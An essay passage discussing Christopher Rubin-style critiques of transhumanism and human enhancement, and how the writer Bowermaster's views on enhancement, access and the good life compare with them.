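Rubin (2006), in *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, reviewed four books on human enhancement and noticed that their authors tend to begin with disabled or sick people, whom everyone wants to help. They then argue that whatever gives sight to the blind could also let healthy people see more of the spectrum, and go on to propose redesigning human beings. Rubin replied that talk of disability assumes a norm of health, which could just as well be a reason to stop. This seems only half right. A doctor can use a norm to judge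 when treatment is finished, but it doesn't follow that going further is wrong. Vaccines, for instance, give people an immunity that no healthy body starts with.

Rubin's complaint about optimism is better, and it nearly applies to Bowermaster, though Rubin doesn't mention him. Rubin said that these writers mention dangers in passing, and only to assure readers that science will overcome them if everyone leaves it alone. Bowermaster's remark about tools and resources is somewhat like this. But he said "may", and his view of DNA screening suggests that he didn't want everyone to leave science alone.

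Rubin also thought the authors had misunderstood what could go wrong. The journalist Joel Garreau had sketched a "Hell" scenario, in which the new technologies fail or escape control, and a "Heaven" scenario, in which they do all that their advocates hope. Rubin pointed out that success might be hellish too. An implant that turns moods on and off would interest pimps and armies that wanted enraged soldiers. He was just as doubtful about fair access. Laser eye surgery became cheap as more clinics offered it, but people won't wait patiently for the price to fall on something they need to survive. In 2018, "Survival of the Richest" raised the related question of whether transhumanists and techno-optimists were, like the billionaires, mainly out to save themselves. Bowermaster's interest in common drugs would be a partial answer, since they are often cheap, but he doesn't make that argument in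 his notes.

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what makes life good. In a passage from his later book *Eclipse of Man*, reprinted in The New Atlantis, Rubin accepts that the modern fight against poverty and disease has been marvellously successful. But he says that intelligence, pleasure and power are good within a human life, and can become meaningless or destructive outside it. Courage, to take an example that isn't his, means little to a being that nothing can hurt. Rubin concludes that transhumanism claims to improve humanity but actually rejects it. The New Atlantis reports that Anissimov credited one of Rubin's essays with helping him see a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking.

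Bowermaster was not among those who wanted humanity to disappear. In 2008 he hoped that its values and sense of purpose would last. He didn't say whether they had to last in human beings, so a civilisation of machines that had inherited human values might fit his wording, though it would hardly satisfy Rubin. Another of the blog's complaints fits him less well. In a reply to the transhumanist Kyle Munkittrick, The New Atlantis charged that many transhumanists have little interest in human excellence because they expect growing power to make it obsolete. In *How Good Can It Get?*, Bowermaster asked how people should define their own best-case scenarios, which is at least a question about what makes a good life.
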